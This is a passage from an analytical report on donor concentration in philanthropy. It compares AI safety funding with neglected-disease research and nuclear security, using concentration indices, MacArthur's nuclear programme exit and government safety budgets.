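The HHI for philanthropic funding is about 7,100, which makes the effective number of funders 1.4. The Gates Foundation's 83.4% share contributes about 6,959 points, and Wellcome's 11.7% contributes about 138. The third-largest philanthropic funder, Spain's Fundació La Caixa, gave about $13 million after more than doubling its funding in 2023, and it adds two points. The remaining foundations gave about $32 million in total. None of them gave more than La Caixa, so together they add at most about four points.

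The all-sector index is much lower, but it can't be calculated exactly because the company figures are pooled. NIH contributes about 1,920 points, the Gates Foundation 345, and other governments, public agencies and foundations roughly 40 combined, for a total of about 2,300.

The all-sector HHI must lie between about 2,300 and 2,480, depending on how the companies' $619 million was divided among them, and the effective number of funders between 4.0 and 4.3. The index would stay close to 2,300 if the money came from many firms of similar size. It would be highest if a single multinational spent the whole $541 million in its category and a single small firm spent the other $78 million. The multinational would then have 13.0% of all funding and add 168 points, and the small firm would add about four. Treating the whole industry as one company, as a reader of the survey's list of top funders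 might, would overstate the HHI at about 2,530.

How the American government is counted matters more than the hidden company figures. The survey lists NIH, the Department of Defense and the aid agency USAID separately, but Congress funds them all. Together with a small amount from the public health agency CDC, they gave $1,968 million, or 47% of all funding. Counting them as one funder raises the HHI by about 300 points and lowers the effective number of funders to between 3.6 and 3.8. Moskovitz's gifts through the Survival and Flourishing Fund raise much the same problem. The agencies may decide independently which research to support, but a general cut to the federal budget could reduce all their funding at once.

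### How the shares have changed

The Gates Foundation's share of philanthropic money fell and then partly recovered. Donor Tracker's *Partner Perspective* puts it at nearly 90% in 2008, a year of record giving by the foundation, and at 76% in 2020, then the lowest on record. Impact Global Health's figures for the change between 2022 and 2023 imply that the foundation gave about $650 million of $804 million in 2022, or 81%. Its share rose to 83% in 2023, the highest since 2015. The survey's scope has grown gradually since 2007, so the comparison with 2008 is less exact than the others.

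The Gates Foundation's share of philanthropic funding has risen since 2020 partly because other funders gave less. After inflation, philanthropists gave almost the same total in 2020 as in 2023. Funders other than the Gates Foundation provided 24% of the 2020 total, so they must have given roughly $220 million that year, compared with $154 million in 2023. Wellcome and Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, account for nearly all of the fall. Wellcome's funding dropped by 26% from its 2020 peak, or about $38 million. Coefficient Giving's funding for this research fell by more than 90%, from at least $27 million to about $3 million.

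Open Philanthropy, AI safety's largest grantmaker, once modestly offset the Gates Foundation's dominance in neglected-disease research, and its cuts made that field more concentrated. The HHI for philanthropic funding rose from about 6,000 in 2020 to 7,100 in 2023, and the effective number of funders fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Impact Global Health wrote that preliminary data for 2024 and later suggested a significant rebound in Open Philanthropy's funding. If Open Philanthropy had given as much in 2023 as it did in 2020, with nothing else changed, the Gates Foundation's share in 2023 would only have dropped from 83% to about 81%.

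The foundation's share of all money also rose, from 15.5% in 2022 to 18.6% in 2023. Its giving grew by almost a fifth, while company spending fell and public funding fell for the fourth year in a row, to 18% below its 2019 peak. Governments provided 63% of the total, their lowest share ever. A foundation can therefore become more important to a field without changing its plans, because governments cut their budgets.

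The whole field's dependence on a few large funders is an old worry. Chapman, Doubell and colleagues (2017) reviewed the survey's first decade in *Neglected Disease Research and Development*. When the review came out, Devex's *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors* quoted Chapman as saying that for ten years "two-thirds of all funding has come from just two donors". He thought the field needed to ask how that had affected research and what to expect over the next decade. The description still fitted in 2023, when the American government and the Gates Foundation supplied 66% of all funding. NIH and the foundation alone supplied 62%.

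### Concentration inside the field

The Gates Foundation's 19% share is an average across the whole field, and some diseases and kinds of recipient depend on the foundation far more. The clearest case is the product development partnership (PDP), a non-profit that develops drugs, vaccines or diagnostics that companies have little commercial reason to develop. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative, which worked with Sanofi on the new sleeping sickness tablets, is one of about a dozen PDPs set up around the turn of the century.

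The foundation provided almost half of the PDPs' money in 2023. Impact Global Health reports that funding to PDPs fell by $16 million, or 5%, which implies a total of about $300 million. The foundation's contribution rose by $12 million, or 9%, which implies that it gave about $145 million, or 48% of the total. Because both percentages are rounded, the true share could be as low as 40% or somewhat above half. The UK, the largest government funder, gave $40 million.

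NIH accounts for much of the contrast with the field as a whole. It dominates public funding, but most of its money goes to other recipients, such as university researchers, so it does much less to reduce PDPs' dependence on Gates. A PDP that loses its Gates grant can't count on NIH to replace it, even though NIH is the bigger funder overall.

Anderson reports that the foundation cut its PDP grants by nearly a quarter in 2024, while the UK raised its own by 55%. On the estimates above, the foundation's grants fell from 3.6 times the UK's to about 1.8 times. By that measure PDP funding became less concentrated, but partly because the biggest funder gave less, which is not what people who want a wider range of funders are hoping for. A fall in the top funder's share helps grantees only if other funders add more than the top funder cuts.

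Research on HIV drugs for poorer countries looks even more concentrated. Essentially all of the $188 million in 2023 came from NIH, the Gates Foundation and industry, which Impact Global Health counts as three funders. But "industry" is a pooled figure for companies, so the real number of funders could be well above three. Company spending on HIV drugs fell by $52 million, or 32%, partly because work on a single daily pill ended. The fall implies that about $110 million remained, nearly 60% of the total. That money could have come from several firms or mostly from one, which matters a great deal for whether the field has a single point of failure.

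Microbicides, products such as gels that people use to prevent HIV infection, are a clearer example because companies supplied none of the money. Only NIH, the Irish government's aid programme and Grand Challenges Canada were still funding them in 2023. Total funding was $21 million, more than 90% below its 2008 peak.

The six least-funded diseases shared $6.2 million, about 0.15% of all funding. Only two funders reported any spending on scabies. Medicines Development for Global Health, an Australian PDP, provided 82% of the $1.6 million, and an Australian government research council provided the rest. That gives an HHI of about 7,000, close to the figure for neglected-disease philanthropy as a whole, even though the Gates Foundation was not one of the funders. The survey may exaggerate this concentration, because six funders had reported spending on scabies a year earlier and two of them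 supplied no data for 2023. Buruli ulcer, a skin infection, received about the same amount, $1.5 million, from ten funders, so a small budget doesn't have to come from only one or two sources.

Research on trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, lost its main funder when a European Commission vaccine project ended. The Commission had spent an average of $1.7 million a year on the project from 2017 to 2021. NIH was then the only funder left, giving just under $0.2 million for diagnostic research in 2022. The survey recorded no trachoma funding in 2023, so there was no reported money to develop a vaccine that has since shown promising results in a phase I trial.

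### Who pays for the survey

Policy Cures Research tells survey participants that the Gates Foundation has funded G-FINDER since it began, and that Open Philanthropy supports the project through core funding, meaning money for the organisation's general costs. The Gates Foundation therefore helps pay for the best measurement of its own dominance in neglected-disease philanthropy. Open Philanthropy is the dominant grantmaker in AI safety.

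This is a reason to check the data, but there is little sign that it has distorted the foundation's share. The foundation would have to omit some of its own grants to look less dominant, which the recipients' returns would tend to expose, or report money that nobody received to look more generous. The NIH figures come from public databases. G-FINDER reports have also included conclusions that a cautious grantee might have left out, such as a 2017 warning about reliance on two donors and the finding that the Gates Foundation's share of philanthropic funding was at an eight-year high.

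Missing funders are a more likely source of error. WHO's *Distribution of R&D funding flows for neglected diseases* warns that G-FINDER underestimates total investment because reporting is incomplete. The Gates Foundation reports every year, while the organisations that don't reply are likely to be small or new to the field, so the omissions probably inflate the foundation's share slightly. Its share would fall from 83% to 75% only if the missing philanthropists had given about $104 million, almost as much as Wellcome. Policy Cures Research says that large funders usually respond and that its staff chase those that don't, so a gap that large is improbable and the 83% is unlikely to be wrong by more than a few points.

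The choice of what to count is harder to check. Impact Global Health sets the scope with an advisory committee of outside experts, and there are good practical reasons to include only new drugs, vaccines and diagnostics. Still, other funders might lead if the survey, which the Gates Foundation pays for, also counted research on health systems. If the foundation stopped funding G-FINDER and nobody else took over, the field could also lose its main record of how much it depends on the foundation.

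## Nuclear security and other fields that have leaned on one foundation

The Gates Foundation has supported neglected-disease research in every year of the G-FINDER survey, so nobody has seen how that field would manage without it. Nuclear security, however, lost its largest philanthropic funder, the MacArthur Foundation, which told grantees in February 2021 that it was winding down its nuclear programme. It made about $30 million in closing grants and ended the programme in 2023. By its own estimate, it had been supplying about 45% of philanthropic money for civil-society groups working on nuclear issues, most of them in the United States.

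These groups include think tanks, university centres and campaigns. They do policy research, train specialists and arrange unofficial talks between experts from rival countries. The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* counts nearly 2,000 nuclear grants since 1984, worth roughly $550 million. One of them funded an early experiment in monitoring weapons, in which American scientists boarded a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles. John Holdren, then a member of MacArthur's board, doubted that anyone else would have paid for it.

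Governments spend far more on nuclear weapons than philanthropists do. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) compares $63.4 billion a year from the American government with less than $50 million from philanthropists. The government figure is largely the cost of having an arsenal, so including it in the total would make every foundation's share negligible without showing where a think tank could apply for money. The shares below are therefore of philanthropic funding only, although some public money does reach outside researchers, for example through the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

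### How large MacArthur's share was

Toma ran the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations that tracks funding in its members' field with Candid, a non-profit that compiles grant records. According to their data, philanthropists gave about $47 million a year to nuclear work between 2014 and 2020. About $15 million of that came from MacArthur, a share of 32%, well below the foundation's own figure of 45%. Three months later, *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever-Present Danger* (2022), which Toma and a colleague wrote for The Chronicle of Philanthropy, put MacArthur's share of 2021 funding at nearly 60%, based on the same group's database, the Peace and Security Funding Map.

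Most of the spread in MacArthur's share seems to come from changes in the total rather than in MacArthur's own giving. A question on a forecasting site, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists the map's total as $83.7 million in 2018, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. If MacArthur had given exactly $15 million every year, its share would have been 18% in 2018, 45% in 2020 and 55% in 2021. The 2020 result matches the foundation's own estimate, but that may be a coincidence, because a different calculation also comes close. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* puts MacArthur's nuclear grants since 2015 at around $20 million a year, which would be 43% of $47 million.

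The 2021 figure is the least reliable. Nearly 60% of $27.2 million is about $16 million, so MacArthur gave roughly its usual amount, while all other funders together gave about $11 million, down from an average of $32 million in the earlier period. They may have cut their giving by two-thirds, but foundations report grants late, and the totals were copied in about 2022, when some of the 2021 grants were probably still missing. MacArthur was also awarding its closing grants around then, and if the map records each grant in full in the year of the award, several years of support would appear in one. The 32% is an average over seven years, which reduces both problems, so it is the best guide to a normal year. The 45% may be a fair description of the field just before MacArthur left.

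None of these sources gives every funder's share, which is needed to calculate the HHI, but the top funder's share sets limits on the index. The index is lowest if all the other funders are tiny, and highest if they are as few and as large as they can be without overtaking MacArthur. With MacArthur at 32%, the highest value would require two other funders at 32% each and a fourth with the remaining 4%.

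| Source of the figure | Years | Total used | MacArthur's share | Possible HHI | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toma | 2014–2020 | $47m a year | 32% | 1,019–3,074 | 3.3–9.8 |
| MacArthur's own estimate | Not stated | Not stated | about 45% | 2,025–4,150 | 2.4–4.9 |
| The Chronicle of Philanthropy | 2021 | about $27m | nearly 60% | 3,600–5,200 | 1.9–2.8 |

AI safety had 1.85 effective funders in 2025. Nuclear security comes close to that only on the 2021 figure, and only if a single other funder supplied all of the remaining 40%. Several other foundations were active, including the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Ploughshares Fund, so its actual number of effective funders must have been higher.

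MacArthur owed part of its position to outlasting other funders. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) reports a former MacArthur vice-president's count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and only 25 in 1994. The W. Alton Jones Foundation and the Ford Foundation withdrew in the following decade. A funder that holds its giving steady while others leave gains a larger share of the field's funding, even if it never intended to.

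### Why MacArthur left

In 2014 MacArthur had 18 programmes on its website, and its new president, Julia Stasch, wanted fewer. She moved the money into what the foundation called Big Bets, each with an ambitious goal and an end date. The goal of the nuclear bet was to end production of material usable in weapons, and eliminate the existing stockpiles, by 2025. This was a hard target, and the timing was bad because the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and relations between the nuclear powers were getting worse.

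ORS Impact, a consultancy that MacArthur hired to assess the programme, reported in February 2021 that it could see no clear path to the programme's intermediate or long-term goals in the time available. The staff who ran the programme gave the same reason for closing it. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater wrote that they "did not see a line of sight" to the goals within the programme's timeframe.

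Grantees thought this explained too little. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* calls it puzzling that, after giving up on one goal, the board did not move the money to nuclear work with better prospects. The consultants had warned against reading their findings as a verdict on the wider field. Valerie Chang, who headed MacArthur's nuclear team, told Inside Philanthropy that the grantees had made a deep and critical difference.

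People in the field pointed to staff changes. John Palfrey succeeded Stasch in 2019 and began reviewing the foundation's priorities. Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme for most of a decade, left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund. On this account, no senior person was left to argue for nuclear work when the board chose what to do next. Both explanations could be true, since the evaluation would explain why MacArthur dropped its strategy and the departures would explain why it didn't adopt another. MacArthur has confirmed only the first. If the second is right, a few job changes at one foundation helped remove about a third of the field's money when most people in the field thought the danger was growing.

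### The closing grants

MacArthur gave grantees about three years' notice and money to adjust. It called this last phase a "capstone". *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (MacArthur Foundation, 2024) shows how the foundation divided nearly $26 million of the roughly $30 million in capstone funding. Ten organisations it considered essential to the field received $12.8 million in flexible support. Thirteen grantees shared $5.5 million to bring new people into nuclear policy, five shared $4.3 million to question the theory of deterrence, and five shared $3.1 million to work on the security risks of expanding nuclear power.

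Only the first of these was mainly meant to keep existing organisations going. The others paid for new work that would need new funders when the capstone ended. That was a strange way to help grantees adjust to MacArthur's exit, but the foundation also hoped to leave the field more diverse and inventive than it had found it.

The date of MacArthur's departure depends on whether you look at commitments or spending. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* dates the foundation's last nuclear grants to 2022. Grantees were still using the money in 2023, and the evaluators' interviews ran until July 2024. A database of commitments would therefore show MacArthur's funding ending in 2022, a year or more before some grantees felt the full loss.

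### Half the field's money, or $5 million a year

People often described the exit as "something like a halving" of philanthropic funding for nuclear security, which would be a loss of $23.5 million out of $47 million. In June 2022, Toma expected a gap of only about $5 million a year once the closing grants ran out, just over a fifth of that amount.

The "halving" counts only the money MacArthur withdrew, and probably rounds up the foundation's own figure of 45%. Toma's estimate is a net loss, which she calculated by subtracting the $10 million a year that Longview Philanthropy expected to give through a new nuclear programme from MacArthur's $15 million a year. Her data imply a fall from $47 million to $32 million, or about a third, without Longview's money, and to $42 million, or 11%, with it.

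Toma was urging new donors to enter the field, so a bigger gap would have helped her argument. She wrote that the size of the gap mattered less than how little money the field had in the first place. But her $5 million figure relied on a single newcomer, and she listed Longview's future giving among her main uncertainties.

Longview had prepared well by hiring Carl Robichaud, who had led nuclear grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation for more than a decade. The money, about $10 million a year, was to come from the Future Fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, five months after Toma's report. That left Longview's nuclear programme with around $500,000 to allocate in 2023. Replacing the $10 million in Toma's calculation with that amount raises the gap to $14.5 million a year, or 31% of the old total.

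"Something like a halving" was therefore too high, and Toma's $5 million was far too low. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* estimated that about $30 million a year remained, close to the $32 million left after subtracting MacArthur's funding from Toma's total. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, had also been looking for donors to the field. Coefficient Giving could have replaced MacArthur's funding several times over, but it had raised its standard for new grants and was concentrating on AI safety and biosecurity. Within two years, the field lost both its main funder and that funder's planned replacement, each of which got its money from a single source.

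### What grantees reported

Two organisations published figures for what they stood to lose. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group with the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff, was receiving $400,000 from MacArthur, or 25% of its $1.6 million annual budget. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation was losing its largest grant, worth $335,000 a year. Tierney (2021), in *‘A big blow’*, gave the center's annual operating budget as around $1.2 million, so the grant covered about 28% of it.

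Both figures come from appeals for donations, which is a reason to expect alarmed language but not false numbers. Losing a quarter of its budget is serious for a small group, but much easier to survive than losing 80%, the share that Todd said Good Ventures often supplied to the AI safety organisations it supported. Tierney, the Center's executive director, sounded calmer once the programme had closed. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports him saying that the organisation was stable and would adjust. The Center was still publishing regularly in November 2026.

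MacArthur's exit affected other grantees to different degrees. Rachel Bronson, who led the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said that the exit "is proving disruptive", though she was grateful for three years' warning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of MacArthur's largest grantees, spent $19.5 million in 2022 and took in only $14 million, but it had net assets of $79 million to draw on. Toma's map of the field suggests that the worst-placed groups were smaller ones that counted MacArthur among very few major funders, and these are also the groups journalists are least likely to cover.

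The fullest evidence comes from MacArthur's evaluators, who held 62 interviews between December 2022 and July 2024, about half with grantees and the rest with outside experts and funders. All ten organisations that received flexible support had looked for other money, and nearly half had found some. Whether or not they had found any, most worried about whether they could carry on as before. A couple thought their organisation or the field was in crisis, a couple were confident, and the rest were mostly anxious but hopeful.

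"Some replacement" could mean a small fraction of the lost grant, because the evaluators counted funding of any form or amount. MacArthur had also chosen these ten organisations for their importance and then supported them for longer. Its nuclear bet had funded 94 organisations, and many of the others probably had weaker prospects. If fewer than half of the ten found any new money during the wind-down, the typical grantee is unlikely to have done better.

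Toma had predicted, with very high confidence, a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The evaluation partly supports this. A few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur had spent $5.5 million of its closing grants on bringing in new people, so some of that work may have been reversed almost immediately. But the evaluation includes no count of how many people left, and a few grantees' observations can't show that the drain was massive.

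Some observers hoped MacArthur's exit would do good. Toma argued that funders sometimes keep a favourite grantee going for years with too little money to achieve much, and that the exit was a chance for weak organisations to merge or close. Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, two groups that campaign against nuclear weapons, were already planning to merge. A few outside commentators thought MacArthur had been right to stop paying for work that had produced few results. This argument is strongest if the remaining money goes to better projects, but it doesn't hold if the groups that close are simply the ones with the fewest other donors.

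### Whether anyone filled the gap

Carnegie became the field's largest philanthropic funder after MacArthur left. In April 2025 it announced a group of funders that would invite and assess proposals together. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) puts launch support at up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million over two years from Carnegie. The other initial members were Founders Pledge, Longview, the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor.

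The $10.2 million, spread over two years, is about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give. Carnegie was already in the field, so its share may not be new money. The other members' share comes to about $3 million a year, a fifth of MacArthur's giving. Some of that may not be new either, because Longview and Founders Pledge had made nuclear grants before.

The grants so far are on the same scale. According to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025*, the consortium's first call drew nearly 500 applications, and the members funded 12 projects with $5.44 million. That is about 8% of the total for promising proposals, which Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts at over $68 million. The roughly $62 million left unfunded suggests that a lack of good ideas did not hold the field back. It doesn't measure the funding lost when MacArthur left, though, because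 the call was open to applicants worldwide and open calls always attract speculative bids.

In January 2026 Carnegie Corporation of New York awarded $8.2 million to twenty organisations. Its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) lists eight of these grants, which total $3.0 million, as results of the consortium's call. Carnegie's $8.2 million and the consortium's $5.4 million therefore overlap by $3.0 million and together come to about $10.7 million. If Carnegie paid for those eight grants in full, only about $2.5 million of the combined total came from the consortium's other members.

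The new money also comes with more restrictions. MacArthur gave its ten favoured grantees an average of $1.28 million each, over several years, to use as they chose. The consortium's twelve awards average about $450,000 and pay for particular projects, such as war games about limited nuclear strikes or a model of the consequences of nuclear conflict. Such grants help organisations that can already pay their rent and senior staff. Toma had argued before the exit that only large, flexible grants let groups take risks and keep good people.

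The money is going to partly different organisations, too. Carnegie's twenty grantees of January 2026 do not include the Arms Control Association or the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The list also omits the Bulletin, the Stimson Center and the Middlebury Institute, all of which had shared in MacArthur's flexible closing grants. Some of these groups may hold Carnegie grants from other years. Even so, a field's total funding can recover without the money returning to the groups that lost it.

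Most of the gap remains. Founders Pledge's figure of about $30 million a year dates from around MacArthur's departure, and the consortium has added a few million dollars at most. When Carnegie launched the consortium, it wrote that support for nuclear policy research had dwindled. A few weeks later, Persbo and Seyle, who work for PAX sapiens, called the situation a "funding crisis". Carnegie and PAX sapiens were both recruiting donors at the time, but the grant figures support their claims.

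If Carnegie's $8.2 million is roughly a year of its nuclear giving and the field receives $30 million, Carnegie's share is about 27%, a little below MacArthur's 32%. Donor concentration in nuclear security has therefore changed much less than total funding, because the second-largest funder became the largest.

### Criminal justice reform and climate change

MacArthur was also the largest funder of criminal justice reform in the United States. Inside Philanthropy, using Candid's data, reported that American grantmakers gave the field $427 million from 2014 to 2018 and that MacArthur supplied 25% of it, or about $21 million a year. MacArthur gave more each year to criminal justice than to nuclear security, but its share of the funding was smaller because Arnold Ventures, the Ford Foundation and the W.K. Kellogg Foundation were also major funders.

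A top-funder share of 25% means that the HHI must lie between 625 and 2,500, and the effective number of funders between 4 and 16. MacArthur planned to end this programme in 2025. Its warnings to other donors about the coming gap had already brought in new money, but grantees were still worried. The director of the John Howard Association, a small group that monitors prisons in Illinois, called MacArthur a "cornerstone funder" and said her organisation would certainly feel its loss.

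Climate work attracts far more philanthropic money than nuclear security does. Coefficient Giving estimates that it received about $9–15 billion in 2023. MacArthur put $458.7 million into its climate programme over roughly a decade, three and a half times as much as it put into its nuclear bet. That was about $50 million a year, around half of one per cent of climate philanthropy or less. If MacArthur left climate work, the field's total funding would hardly change, although particular grantees might suffer badly.

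A funder would have to give $0.9–1.5 billion a year to account for 10% of climate philanthropy. If Coefficient Giving had spent all of its 2025 giving, more than $1 billion, on climate change, its share would have been roughly 7–11%. Matching its 72% share of AI safety would take $6.5–10.8 billion a year. The fortune behind most AI safety grants therefore could not dominate climate philanthropy at its present rate of spending, though the largest climate funder and its share can't be worked out from these figures.

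A field's size only partly explains how concentrated its funding is. Neglected-disease research receives about twenty times as much philanthropic money as nuclear security did in a normal year, yet the Gates Foundation provides 83% of it, compared with MacArthur's 32% share in nuclear security. Whether one very rich donor has taken up a cause seems to matter at least as much as the cause's total funding.

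### Why these fields are not a random sample

Comparing AI safety with fields chosen because they are known for depending on a single foundation makes it look more ordinary than it would beside philanthropy in general. A field usually gets that reputation because its top-funder share is high, so choosing this way fills the comparison with concentrated fields. Besides neglected diseases and nuclear security, the obvious candidates include farmed animal welfare, which Coefficient Giving also funds heavily, and tobacco control in poorer countries, where Bloomberg Philanthropies is prominent.

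Suppose the largest funder gives between 10% and 35% of the money in forty fields, and between 50% and 90% in ten others. An analyst who asks experts which fields depend on one foundation will hear mostly about those ten, and a share of 72% will look typical among them. Among all fifty fields, it might be the fifth highest. Both comparisons are correct, but only the one with all fifty fields shows whether 72% is unusual.

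The examples are also biased towards fields whose largest funder left, because journalists have less reason to calculate a funder's share when it stays. MacArthur's share of nuclear funding drew close interest because the foundation was leaving, and Inside Philanthropy mentioned its 25% share of criminal justice funding in an article about its exits. Because MacArthur was the leading funder in both fields and ended both programmes in one change of strategy, the two cases offer less evidence about foundations in general than two cases with different funders would.

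A field's boundaries can also follow a funder's interests. According to data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, less than 1% of peace and security funding in 2021 went to nuclear issues. MacArthur's nuclear grants, which made up nearly 60% of nuclear funding, were therefore less than 0.6% of all peace and security funding. People talk about "nuclear security philanthropy" as a field partly because a few foundations ran programmes with that name. If an analyst defines a field by the subject of a large funder's programme, that funder is almost certain to have a high share of the field's funding.

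Some omissions have the opposite effect. A small field that loses its only funder may disappear from the records, as trachoma research did in G-FINDER's figures for 2023, and researchers rarely measure very small causes with one or two donors. A full list would include many of these fields, and their top-funder shares could be far above AI safety's. The fairest comparison would probably use fields above some minimum size, since a cause that receives $1 million a year can easily have one donor for reasons that don't apply to one that receives $500 million.

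For a better sample, an analyst could draw subject categories at random from a large grants database such as Candid's, leave out the very small ones, and calculate the largest funder's share in each. Candid's data were good enough to give a figure for criminal justice reform, so the method is practical, although it would miss donors who give anonymously or through companies they control. Until someone does this, the current comparison is still useful because the direction of its bias is known. If AI safety stands out even among fields chosen for their dependence on one foundation, it would probably stand out further in a random sample, but if it looks ordinary among them, it could still be unusual among fields in general.

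## Putting the fields on the same basis

Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of AI safety philanthropy in 2025, and the Gates Foundation supplied 19% of all funding for neglected-disease research in 2023. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 19% is a share of a total that includes government and company funding, while the 72% is a share of philanthropy alone. The sources for the two fields also differ in when they count a grant, what work they cover and which years they describe. Some of these differences hardly affect AI safety's figure, but one could cut it by three-quarters.

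### Comparing philanthropy with philanthropy

The simplest correction is to leave governments and companies out of every field. Coefficient then accounts for 72% of AI safety giving, or 67% excluding its fund for global catastrophic risks in general, while the Gates Foundation accounts for 83% of neglected-disease giving. MacArthur accounted for about 32% of nuclear security giving in a normal year, or 45% by its own estimate. AI safety is therefore less concentrated than neglected-disease research and more concentrated than nuclear security.

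Other philanthropists gave 38 cents to AI safety for every dollar from Coefficient in 2025. In the other fields, the equivalent is 20 cents for every dollar from the Gates Foundation and, in a normal year, more than two dollars for every dollar from MacArthur.

The order of the three fields is fairly secure. Combining all the doubtful assumptions in Manifund's table puts Coefficient's share between 60% and 75%, still below 83%. The bottom of that range is close to the "nearly 60%" reported for MacArthur in 2021, but that figure is the least reliable of the nuclear ones.

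The Gates and MacArthur foundations give away their own money, so their shares of funding are both donor shares and grantmaker shares. Coefficient's 72% is only a grantmaker share. The closest donor equivalent is Good Ventures' share, roughly estimated at 58%. That is 25 percentage points below the Gates Foundation's share, compared with 11 for Coefficient's, but it still puts AI safety above nuclear security if either of the lower MacArthur figures is used.

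### Adding government money

The other way to make the fields comparable is to add government and company money to AI safety's total. Nobody runs a survey like G-FINDER for AI safety, so it helps to first work out how much added money would change the comparison.

The Gates Foundation provides 18.6% of all neglected-disease funding. For Coefficient's $409 million to be the same share of AI safety funding, the total would have to be about $2.20 billion. Philanthropists gave AI safety $566 million, so governments and companies would have to supply the other $1.63 billion, or $2.89 for every philanthropic dollar. In neglected-disease research, they supply $3.49 for every philanthropic dollar. AI safety would need less because Coefficient provides a smaller share of its field's philanthropic funding than Gates does.

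This break-even figure is $1.26 billion if we count only Coefficient's Navigating Transformative AI Fund, and $1.75 billion if we use the highest estimate of Coefficient's giving.

The comparison also depends on which part of neglected-disease research serves as the benchmark. Wanyoike (2025), in *Top funders for malaria-related research and development globally*, reports that the Gates Foundation contributed $174.5 million to malaria research in 2024, or 24% of the total. That implies a total of about $730 million, much closer to AI safety's size than the $4.2 billion for all neglected diseases. With a 24% benchmark, the break-even falls to $1.14 billion. The infographic gives no source, but it groups companies under "aggregate industry" as G-FINDER does, so its figures probably come from that survey.

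Britain has the clearest government budget for AI safety. Its science and technology ministry allocates the AI Security Institute £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year, then £60 million a year until 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). At about $1.32 to the pound, the 2025/26 allocation is $87 million. Adding it to the philanthropic total lowers Coefficient's share from 72% to 63%.

The institute also runs grant programmes. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. In July 2025 the institute launched a larger programme, the Alignment Project, with over £15 million, and the total reached £27 million when it announced the first 60 awards. The backers include Schmidt Sciences, which is already in the philanthropic total, as well as Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business and the Canadian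 AI Safety Institute. Nobody has published how much each contributed, so the £27 million can't be divided among government, philanthropy and companies.

The table below adds these programmes to the company pledges in Manifund's bulletin. It counts one year's worth of each fixed-term pledge and the full amount of everything else.

| Source | Amount | Counted here ($m) | Why the figure may be too high |
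|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute budget, 2025/26 | £66m | 87 | Planned rather than actual spending |
| Alignment Project | £27m | 36 | Part philanthropic, part probably in the row above |
| Challenge Fund | £5m | 7 | Probably in the institute's budget |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | over $10m | 10 | Part philanthropic, and paid mostly over two years |
| NVIDIA | $250m over five years | 50 | Computing time, pledged in October 2026 |
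| Mercor | $5m | 5 | Partly services, announced in September 2026 |
| Total | | 195 | |

Mercor, which supplies experts to help train AI models, will make part of its contribution in those experts' time. G-FINDER doesn't count gifts in kind, so it would exclude that time and NVIDIA's computing time. Even with everything included, the total of $195 million is only 12% of the break-even amount, and Coefficient's share would still be 54%.

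The table leaves out most of what other governments spend. In the United States, for example, AI Forge, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, funds university research on how to interpret AI models, control them and make them more reliable. Its next awards will be about $1.5 million each, so it would take roughly 960 of them to close the remaining gap.

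If all other governments together spent five times the British institute's budget, or $435 million, the total from governments and companies would be $630 million and Coefficient's share would be about 34%. That is less than half of 72% but still well above 19%. Government money could therefore lower Coefficient's share a good deal, but it would have to be many times the British budget to bring the share down to 19% by itself.

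It would also have to keep growing. DSIT describes the institute's allocation as money to maintain current operations, and £60 million a year will buy less as prices rise. Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. If it does, and the other grantmakers' forecasts are right, the break-even for that year will be about $3.5 billion.

### Counting companies' own safety work

AI companies' spending on their own safety researchers is the biggest unknown in the all-sector total. Beyond the $195 million in the table, it would take another $1.44 billion to bring Coefficient's share of all funding down to the Gates Foundation's 19%. If a safety researcher costs a company $1 million a year in pay, benefits and computing time, that is about 1,440 researchers across the industry. At $2 million each, it is 720. Neither number is implausible for an industry of this size, so Coefficient's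 share could be close to 54% or below 19%.

Leaving this work out would skew the comparison, because companies' spending on their own projects makes up 15% of the total for neglected-disease research. But including all of it would skew the comparison the other way, because G-FINDER strictly limits what companies can count. For some products, the first survey counted only work meant specifically for developing countries, so that ordinary commercial research wouldn't swamp the figures (Moran, Guzman and colleagues, 2009, *Neglected Disease Research and Development: How Much Are We Really Spending?*).

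For example, if a pneumonia vaccine covered strains found in both rich and poor countries, a company could count only its trials, registration and follow-up studies in the developing countries that needed it. HIV drugs counted only if they met needs such as children's doses or slow-release versions. Under these rules, HIV drug research made up less than $1 million of the more than $1 billion that a survey recorded for HIV as a whole in 2007.

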